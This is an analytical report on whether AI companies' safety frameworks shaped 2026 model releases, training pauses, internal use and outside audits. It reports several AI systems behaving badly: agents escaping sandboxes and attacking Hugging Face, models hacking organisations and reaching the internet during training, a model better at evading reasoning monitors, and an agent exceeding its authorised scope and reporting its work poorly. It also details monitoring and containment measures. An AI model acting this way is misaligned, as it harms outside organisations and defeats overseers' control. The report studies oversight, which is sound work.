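OpenAI's framework forbids releasing a Critical model without sufficient safeguards. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its safeguards. It then concluded, in the framework's words, that they were sufficient. This is the clearest case from 2026 of a written threshold leading to a delay.

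#### Did OpenAI specify the safeguards in time?

OpenAI appears to have first published its safeguard requirements for the Critical level on 1 September, in the post announcing that Astra had reached that level and that its safeguards were good enough, so outsiders had no time to object to the requirements before OpenAI applied them. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

The company may have had a written standard internally before then. Its early precautions included monitoring all of Astra's work with tools from 7 August, according to Constantin. But Astra already had its cyber abilities when the company tested it in early August, so the public standard came after the model.

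The standard requires safeguards to "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems or to attack well-protected targets from start to finish. Safeguards must also quickly detect and contain dangerous actions that the model takes on its own. The standard doesn't set a numerical threshold for either requirement.

OpenAI did publish numbers for the safeguards. In its tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. Classifiers and account monitoring add further protection.

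OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack on their own initiative. It gave them extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get into those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

These are large improvements over the previous model, but OpenAI did not state in advance what refusal rate it would need, so nobody can tell whether 85% would also have been sufficient. The framework made OpenAI stop and build safeguards but left it to decide how extensive they had to be.

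#### What the delay cost

The restrictions affected customers. OpenAI first gave the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards might mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent through OpenAI's programming interface would stop. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

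The release came four weeks after the August warning. OpenAI had not announced a launch date to measure the delay from, so it may have been shorter or longer than four weeks.

Astra also bears on the suspicion that developers accept a dangerous finding only when they already have the safeguards for it. OpenAI acted on a possible Critical rating in August, before its protections were finished, which counts against the suspicion. But it confirmed the rating only when it could also announce that the protections were ready, as the suspicion would predict. The company may have needed the weeks in between to finish testing the model, or it may have preferred to present the problem together with the solution.

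### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that can browse the web and use apps by itself, less than a month after releasing its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a report on the website of KBC, Kenya's public broadcaster. She said it did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised and fell short in how it told them about its work.

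An agent that exceeds its instructions does not clearly fall under any of the three dangers OpenAI's framework tracks. But for a model with Critical cyber ability, *Path to Astra* also requires protection against unauthorised actions by the model. If GPT-6.1 was at least as good at hacking as GPT-6, the shortfall could have blocked its release under the framework. Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models that go to users, which could mean the framework or a separate company standard.

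The decision was surprising because OpenAI had just praised GPT-6 Astra for the same quality. On 1 September it called that model its most aligned to date and far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. That good result evidently did not carry over to the next version. Waiting was also easier for OpenAI than in August, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra, a very strong model, and the delay only withheld an improvement on it.

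OpenAI was still withholding GPT-6.1 on 18 November. It acknowledged in a post that day that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". In the report on KBC's website, Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, called the hold a welcome sign but argued that government-approved regulators should also verify safety.

### Meta's Muse and Anthropic's November postponement

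In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the company's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He was suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and the delay served as evidence that companies can manage the problem themselves. That does not make the delay insincere, but it is a reason to want more detail before attributing it to Meta's framework.

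Anthropic announced a broader postponement on 30 November. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports more narrowly that Anthropic delayed the release of "some" frontier models until it could better detect and prevent misuse. Many headlines combined this with a separate decision to delay the training of the next model by six weeks.

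Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* says more bluntly that the company postponed the releases because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent potential misuse. A safety framework should probably require a delay after such a finding, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the company's recent steps as "voluntary and unilateral" and as a first move towards the laws he would like to see. If those steps include the postponed releases, Anthropic again went further than its policy required.

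Safety delays predate 2026. In a smaller case in July 2025, OpenAI postponed releasing an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, to run more safety tests. It released the model the following month. The model was not OpenAI's strongest, but the company could not have recalled it after release, so a final check was more valuable.

### Models released before their safety reports

Developers also released strong models without publishing a safety report on time. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as an experimental model in March 2025 but did not publish its model card (a short form of system card) until April. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. Neither company withdrew its model in the meantime.

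A company that publishes its report late may have finished its tests and judged the risk acceptable before release, then written up the results slowly. But once the model is public, nobody can use the report to argue against releasing it. The delay also costs the developer little, since customers can start paying before outsiders can read the evidence.

OpenAI decides which models count as frontier models, so it also decides which releases need a report. When it updated its framework in April 2025, it promised to continue publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". In the same week it released GPT-4.1 without a system card because, it said, the model was not a frontier model.

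At about that time, journalists reported that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. According to The Decoder, Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness at OpenAI, responded that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Both accounts can be true, because automated tests can finish in a day what once took weeks, but a shorter review still gives experts less time to find unexpected dangers.

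Even Anthropic's cautious release of Mythos Preview led to a dispute about when its risk discussion was due. The company's policy requires this discussion for significantly more capable models, and Anthropic published it in the system card of 7 April. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a critical post, argues that this was later than the policy required and cites evidence about the launch partners. When a company gives a model to selected customers first, whether it has met such a requirement on time can depend on what counts as a "release".

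Google DeepMind's current framework does not commit the company to publishing its decisions, so a repeat of the Gemini 2.5 Pro publication delay would not breach the framework, though it might break another promise or a law.

### What else could explain the delays?

The Hugging Face incident in July gave OpenAI an obvious reason for caution in August besides its framework. In a post on 18 August, OpenAI said that both the incident and Astra's possible Critical rating had made stronger safeguards more urgent. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

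The safeguards partly indicate which cause led to which measure. OpenAI's limits on advanced cyber functions and its training against harmful requests address misuse, the danger the Critical threshold describes most directly. OpenAI developed the bait test in response to the Hugging Face incident, and monitoring for unauthorised actions addresses the same concern. OpenAI might well have added that monitoring even without a framework.

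But an incident does not reliably lead to a pause or delay. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from several developers. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. Two weeks later, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By contrast, Meta disclosed a delay in September, after it became public on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a security test.

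Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview more than three months before the first disclosure on the list, so public embarrassment over these break-ins cannot explain the decision. A more cynical explanation is that calling a model too dangerous to release can advertise it. Anthropic did gain attention, but it also gave up nine weeks of general sales of a model that outperformed its other products, and the danger it described was concrete.

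Amodei says he hopes caution will be rewarded. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, so that those companies would copy it. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. By this account, a company holds a model back partly for the sake of its reputation, and that reputation helps spread its restraint to other companies.

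Investors may also have influenced these decisions. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. A delay could reduce expected revenue, but a serious accident could do more damage. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and it announced the postponed releases 11 days later. It had already raised $81 billion, so the announcement could not lower the price at which it sold those shares.

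Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. That does not show that the company expected them to rise, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Nolan also notes that Anthropic faced growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally, which gave it another reason to demonstrate caution.

**Government pressure** After Washington restricted Fable 5 in June, every American developer knew that the government might restrict a new model within days of its launch. That risk could have made OpenAI more careful with Astra. Government pressure is a weaker explanation for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld about two months before the executive order. In November, Anthropic was campaigning for new laws, and its campaign would be more credible if it had already started to follow the rules it was asking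 for.

The product-quality explanation is strongest for GPT-6.1 Astra. Few customers want an agent that does things they did not authorise and then describes its work badly, even if it harms nobody, so OpenAI might have held such a model back for commercial reasons alone. The explanation fails for Mythos Preview, where the concern was that the model was too capable. It also explains little about GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI placed the tightest restrictions on the model's strongest capabilities.

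A developer that is short of computing power may prefer to serve only a few partners. Anthropic did not give this reason for its decision on Mythos Preview, but outsiders can't easily rule it out. At OpenAI, a safeguard itself used some of the computing power. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing a task needs, so with a fixed number of chips the company could do only about 83% (1 ÷ 1.2) of the work it did before. If a model came out later for that reason, the safeguard would still have caused the delay.

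A company may have several of these motives at once, and its executives may not know which one was decisive. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but adds that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious. GPT-6 Astra is the strongest case for a framework having affected a release, because OpenAI had written the rule more than a year earlier, tested the model against it and changed the release. Even there, the Hugging Face incident probably made OpenAI apply the rule more strictly.

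### How often did developers hold a model back?

A rough count is possible for OpenAI and Anthropic, which made all the decisions described above except Meta's. From January 2025 to November 2026, the two companies released at least these 15 major models and systems to the public:

- **Anthropic (9):** Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5
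- **OpenAI (6):** GPT-4.5, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

This count is a minimum because it omits smaller models and several intermediate versions. Adding Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, which the companies finished but did not release generally, brings the total to 17.

A hold here is a developer's decision to withhold or delay a named frontier model, or limit access to it, with safety as the public reason. Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra qualify (3 out of 17, or about 18%). The company was clearly following its framework only with GPT-6 Astra (1 out of 17, or about 6%).

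The definition excludes OpenAI's open-weight model, which was not at the frontier, and the restriction of Fable 5, which the government imposed. It also excludes Anthropic's November postponement, because the number of models involved is unknown. Extra safeguards are a form of constraint, but they do not count as a hold on their own. Including them would add Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, among others.

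The share of models held back depends heavily on which releases are counted. If the two companies actually released 30 models, the holds would be 3 of 32, or about 9%. The timing of the holds is more informative than their share. None of the eight listed models from before April 2026 met the definition of a hold, but three of the nine since then did. Either developers became more willing to hold models back, or the models became dangerous enough to need it, or both.

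The true share would be higher if some delays or cancellations never became public. If the two companies had secretly delayed three more of the 15 models they eventually released, the share would be 6 out of 17, or 35%. If they had instead cancelled three models that nobody outside the companies had heard of, it would be 6 out of 20, or 30%.

Frameworks may plausibly have delayed or stopped releases without public disclosure. A company that has not announced a launch date does not need to explain a delay, and one that stops a project early may never name the model. Even the GPT-6.1 decision first became public through the *Wall Street Journal*. A framework could also affect early development without producing a case to count, for example if engineers abandon a design because they know it would fail the safety review.

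Publicity can also bias the count in the other direction. A company with an unfinished product has an incentive to blame the delay on safety, particularly when investors and politicians reward caution. The count also gives every hold equal weight, although GPT-6 Astra was released to the public within four weeks of the first warning and GPT-6.1 Astra was still unreleased after seven.

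## Do the judgements cover training and internal use?

Frontier safety frameworks focus on release, but a model can cause harm before any customer uses it. Thieves can steal its weights, employees can misuse it, and a model that can run code may do things nobody asked for. In 2026, several models broke into other organisations' systems while still in training or testing. None of the three main frameworks clearly required anyone to decide, before training or testing a model, that the risk of doing so was acceptable.

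A developer usually pretrains a model on large amounts of text, then improves it by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, and training reinforces the behaviour that earned high scores. Many of these tasks involve running code or using websites, so the developer places the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it away from real systems. Employees may then work with the model for weeks before the public hears of it, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview.

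### What the frameworks require before release

Google DeepMind has to judge the residual risk of misuse only before an external deployment. Its framework exempts internal deployment and further development, because the company thinks background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by employees. For models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control, the judgement also covers "high-risk internal deployment", but not further development.

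The condition on securing model weights has no such exemption, which makes sense because a thief gains as much from an unreleased model as from a released one.

Google DeepMind's judgement on internal use may come late. It applies once a model has reached a capability level, but the company commits to a full capability assessment only before the first external release. The company does test some earlier versions, and it may notice that AI is speeding up its research. Even so, staff could use a model for high-risk tasks before an assessment shows that those tasks needed approval. The framework partly addresses this with a lower threshold for models that can get around basic oversight. Once a model reaches that threshold, the company periodically reviews the risk from internal use and adds safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable.

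OpenAI has to apply its High security controls while it develops a model with High capability, but it does not need safeguards against misuse until external release. If the High capability is in cybersecurity, the company also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment". Safeguards do not have to sufficiently minimize the risk during development unless the model reaches the Critical level.

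For AI self-improvement, the High level requires only the security controls. This is odd, because the danger arises mainly inside the company. A model reaches this level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and it can have that effect without being released.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls it the first model at High for self-improvement that OpenAI has deployed externally. The company had already used it internally, and the card's wording leaves open whether an earlier internal model had also reached High. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and internal security for the model, which also had a Critical cyber rating. But in some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning, one of the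 safeguards OpenAI relies on when staff use a model. Mowshowitz does not expect the company's measures to be enough "if it mattered most".

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* adds little here. Under it, OpenAI's risk assessment "may take place" during development, so an early assessment is allowed but not required.

Anthropic relies mainly on publication. Its Risk Reports must cover every public model and any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, that includes any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic identifies such a model and has not published an analysis of comparable risks, it must publish one within 30 days. The next Risk Report must also explain how the company decided to use the model internally and whether the decision still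 looks reasonable.

Under these rules, outsiders could learn about a dangerous model that Anthropic never sells. However, the 30 days start when the company determines that the model is riskier, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. If staff start using a model on 1 March and the company makes the determination on 15 April, it can publish as late as 15 May, after 75 days of use. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, so someone may have weighed the risk earlier, but the public would not see the reasoning until afterwards.

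A model's ability to help with biological weapons does not trigger the rule while the model stays inside the company. Anthropic does recommend that developers guard against malicious insiders once a model can automate AI research. It says the controls should be strong enough that even a chief executive could not easily get around the rules on internal use, but it has not promised to meet this recommendation itself.

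### Models that broke into outside systems

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 began as a test of hacking ability. According to METR's investigation, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in the test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

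The break-ins by Claude and by Meta's Muse model also happened during security tests, which were misconfigured in Claude's case. Google disclosed an incident too.

OpenAI's models had also gained unintended access to Australian government websites during training and testing. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and admitted that it had responded badly, according to *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения* in The Geek, a Russian technology site. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

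It is unclear whether anyone at these companies had decided before the tests that their risk was acceptable. Google DeepMind's framework did not require such a decision for further development. Anthropic had rated the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models as low or very low when it announced Mythos Preview, but such a rating concerns a model's general tendencies, not whether a particular test is properly cut off from the internet.

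Whether OpenAI's framework covered its test with 1,200 agents depends on what counts as "deployment". The company had treated models as High in cybersecurity since February, so a large-scale internal deployment would have needed safeguards against misaligned behaviour. The test was certainly large, but a company could reasonably say that testing a model is not deploying it. If the test did count as deployment, OpenAI seems to have lacked required safeguards. Otherwise, the framework gave little guidance on how to contain a very risky use of the model.

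Requiring OpenAI to make a determination might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI would have relied on the same low estimate of the model's ability and could easily have approved the test. A fixed requirement to monitor every test involving tools would have depended less on that estimate.

Monitoring would probably have helped. According to Business Today, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. In the original incident, the agents did not breach Hugging Face until more than 30 hours after that point. The replay was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had expanded the system after this incident and knew what the system should find. But with a margin of 30 hours, even a slower system might have given staff time to intervene.

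### The pauses in training

OpenAI first responded by stopping its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters. It then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). These assessments were effectively acceptable-risk decisions about training and testing, stages at which its framework had required few such decisions.

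In August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, four days before it published its safeguard requirements for Critical models. If the run involved a model at the Critical level, the framework required OpenAI to have specified those requirements by the restart, but not to have published them.

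OpenAI also requires monitoring for RL training and tests that give tools to any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Someone with access to the logs could check whether staff followed this rule.

The framework's halt at the Critical level could explain the paused work on Astra, but it does not explain the restrictions on code and tools, which came after the Hugging Face incident and covered frontier models more broadly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes the company acknowledging that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities.

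On 20 September, a model in training got past its network restrictions and reached the live internet. This time, the new monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a member of staff began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. It resumed training on 1 October. Accounts differ on how well the company understood the escape by then. Business Today attributes it to a network configuration error, while The Geek reports that OpenAI repaired several weaknesses but could not establish the exact route. If The Geek is right, resuming training was another acceptable-risk decision, because the original route might still have been open. The 2025 framework gives no specific test for when training may restart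 after an escape.

Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk RL training for several weeks. In November, it delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. It said the delay was unrelated to any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report on a Greek technology site. Outside a few situations involving competitors, Anthropic's policy promises only to "strongly consider" a pause, so it probably did not require the RL pause or the pretraining delay.

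OpenAI has said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. Anthropic cited the same problem when it dropped its promise to pause alone. Both companies nevertheless stopped some training for a time, which suggests that short pauses are feasible. A pause of a year, or one that lasted until a company had security against state hackers, would be much harder to sustain.

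### Safety cases and reviews between stages

In its September guidelines on safety cases, OpenAI called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL training run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the more specific recommendations. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, and should attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses. They should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and run live monitoring that can pause training automatically. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that would block progress. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

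OpenAI's account of 18 November also covers those stages, with a safety review before each. During research, the company relies mainly on containment and trains models without live internet access. Once a model enters internal use, employees can connect it to the wider internet, company messages and code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring. According to IT之家, a system called Control Room can stop further model output in a research workload within 35 seconds of an order.

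Reviews between stages might not have prevented the July and September incidents, because both happened during research, before a model had to pass the review for internal use. Safety cases could fill this gap for RL training if OpenAI required one for every major run. But the July incident happened in an evaluation, and a similar evaluation outside a training run might need neither a safety case nor a review, although OpenAI's monitoring rule would now cover it.

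OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed a check that could apply earlier. Developers would have to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to exceed an agreed capability limit. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate perplexity during pretraining, long before they have a product to release.

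According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing a perplexity threshold. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce it.

### Which measures are written into a framework?

| Measure | Stage | Status |
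|---|---|---|
| **Google DeepMind:** security for model weights | Development and deployment | In the framework, with room for alternatives |
| **Google DeepMind:** judgement on AI research and misalignment risks | High-risk internal use and release | In the framework |
| **OpenAI:** security controls at High, and safeguards or a halt at Critical | Development | In the framework |
| **OpenAI:** safeguards against misaligned behaviour for models at High in cybersecurity | Large-scale internal use | In the framework |
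| **OpenAI:** compulsory monitoring | RL training and tests with tools | Company rule announced in August 2026 |
| **OpenAI:** safety cases | RL training | Guidelines, with a framework promised |
| **OpenAI:** safety reviews | Moves from research to internal use and release | Practice described in November 2026 |
| **Anthropic:** published analysis of riskier models | Internal use | In the policy |
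| **OpenAI and Anthropic:** pauses in 2026 | Training and testing | Mostly individual decisions |

The written rules in the table all predate the July disclosures, and most of the measures that followed are practices rather than written rules. OpenAI could drop its 30-minute rule on alerts without amending the 2025 framework. It could also exempt an urgent project from a safety case, since it has not yet published the framework that would make safety cases compulsory. The company may well keep these measures voluntarily, because they protect it from further embarrassment and its first embedded outside assessments focus on training and internal use, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

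Anthropic's policy gives more permanence to safeguards described in a Risk Report. The company promises either to keep its practice in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy changes. For example, if a report described the isolation of training environments, Anthropic could still weaken that isolation, but it would have to disclose a noteworthy change, generally in a later report. Readers might learn of the change only months after training under the weaker rules.

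## Can outsiders check a developer's judgement?

Outsiders can study a developer's framework, which is public, but to check a particular decision they need evidence that the developer holds. Researchers who have studied the frameworks mostly find the commitments too vague for anyone to tell afterwards whether a company kept them. Checks on decisions have improved since 2025, especially at Anthropic, where METR has seen enough private evidence to question one of the company's findings. But Anthropic removed much of that evidence from the public version.

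### How much do the frameworks commit companies to?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, and they adapted their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In their ideal framework, a company states its risk tolerance, pairs each measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards, and pauses if it cannot meet a standard. For example, once a model passes a certain score on a biology test, its classifiers might have to block a certain share of dangerous requests.

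Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A hypothetical company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

| Area | Best practice of all companies combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| **Governance** | 75% | 20% |
| **Treating risks** | 54% | 21% |
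| **Identifying risks** | 47% | 16% |
| **Analysing and evaluating risks** | 39% | 17% |

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many of their thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders can't easily examine it. They add that a stated tolerance gives outsiders a baseline for noticing if the company later accepts more risk.

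The wording of the commitments causes a similar problem. Most companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to important actions such as pausing development. It is often unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying which ones. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may be pragmatic while the technology is uncertain, but it leaves outsiders with little to assess before the danger arrives.

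Some companies have weakened their commitments when revising their frameworks, without clear justification. If a company publishes no log of its changes, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a sensible adaptation from a weakened commitment. Anthropic publishes one, which is how outsiders know it narrowed its security standard shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4.

The largest gap between common and best practice is in governance. In banking and other high-risk industries, a senior risk officer can challenge colleagues who want to proceed for commercial reasons. Only Anthropic described a similar position in detail, and it scored 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the other eight companies scored zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit. These failings are the easiest to correct, because a company can appoint a risk officer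 without any advance in AI testing.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (September 2025), Coggins, Saeri and colleagues sorted the clauses of OpenAI's framework by how strongly they push someone towards an action. The weakest clauses only allow the action, stronger ones encourage or request it, and the strongest demand it and leave no way to avoid it.

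By this method, OpenAI's framework requests tests for a few dangers but does not demand any. Coggins and colleagues classify the clause that denies the Safety Advisory Group a "filibuster" as allowing the chief executive to bypass risk evaluations. They read the clause on board oversight as a request for accountability, because it does not guarantee that the board will act.

The analysis is useful for finding where the chief executive has a choice, but its headline result, that the framework demands nothing, is less informative than it sounds. One reason the researchers give is that the framework is only a PDF file, but by that standard no voluntary policy could demand anything, however strict its wording. They also compare the framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk, including environmental harm and unfair discrimination, which a policy on catastrophes was never meant to cover.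 Although the chief executive can overrule the advisers, the text still forbids releasing a highly capable model unless its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk.

The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is a broader scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced technology. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and Meta a D+. None of the other five companies did better than a D−. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C.

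The trend in the grades is harder to interpret. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), all three companies had a C+ for their frameworks. By the July edition, Anthropic's grade had risen even though it had dropped its promise to pause in the meantime, and Google DeepMind's had fallen even though it had added a tier of thresholds. Yet Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents weakened commitments as the main finding of the July index. The grades and the finding can both be right. Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports in the same revision that removed the pause, and a single grade cannot show that a company became more open about its risks but less committed to limiting them.

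Scoring written commitments is also different from scoring conduct. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's actions may not match its documents, and that they checked whether commitments exist, not how good they are. A company could raise its score by writing down more promises without changing anything else. Anthropic gets no credit for withholding Claude Mythos Preview, because its policy did not require it to.

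The comparison with older industries also sets a high standard. Aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young. The field's youth is a fair excuse for the weak scores on risk analysis, but a poor one for the missing risk officers and auditors.

### What companies publish about their decisions

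For most models, the main public evidence is the system card, which describes the developer's tests, their results and the safeguards. A good card contains enough detail for readers to question its conclusions. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, for instance, gives the design of the plant biology exercise, so readers can see that no team worked without the model. But the developer chooses the tests and summarises the results, and readers usually get the card on the day of the release or later.

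Anthropic's Risk Reports include a review of past decisions. The August 2026 report covers each type of risk separately, assigns each an overall level, and makes recommendations for the whole industry.

However, the reports lag behind events. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report describes the situation on 15 July, and that a month now seems like a long time. The report also covers models that outsiders cannot try. Mowshowitz could only guess whether one of them, which he calls "Model 2", was a specialised internal tool or too dangerous to release.

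#### When does someone else have to review the report?

Anthropic's policy requires an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version. This makes some sense, because anyone can review an argument that is published in full, but someone with access should review it when parts are withheld.

The weakness is that Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. If it wrongly concludes that a model is not, it doesn't have to let an outsider check that conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that in other cases the company promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking external review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review but had not requested one for the August report. Mowshowitz thinks it should at least request one for the next report.

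The policy also provides for a third party to review, about once a year, whether Anthropic has complied with its main procedural commitments. The reviewer can check, for example, whether the Risk Report came out within six months, whether the right executives approved it and whether at least 200 employees received the full text. The reviewer does not decide whether the risk was low or whether the benefits justified it.

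An auditor would struggle to go beyond a procedural review under Anthropic's present policy. Auditing a decision requires a standard to compare it with, and Anthropic's test has no measure of benefit and no ceiling on risk. A procedural review can still catch skipped steps, but it would not catch a bad conclusion reached by a company that followed every step.

### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

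Anthropic has invited reviews that its policy did not require. METR did the first in October 2025. Anthropic had argued in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to sabotage important work in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR's reviewers saw the report with and without redactions, and they agreed with this conclusion in their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

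In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) assessed the original of 11 February and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match a revision METR had received on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers that revision. The reviewers thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in some places.

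#### The survey of 16 employees

METR was much more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded, mainly from its survey of 16 employees, that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it.

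Their most serious criticism of the survey is that the answer options given to employees were too coarse. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 with modestly better tools could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low.

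The survey's presentation may also have influenced the answers. Employees were told in the introduction that the survey was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the five employees whose first answers implied a higher risk, but METR saw no reason in the summaries it received to think that the company had pressed them strongly.

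METR also found a mistake in the count. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. In fact, 15 employees put the chance below 50%, and one answer was missing.

Finally, METR objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR said progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

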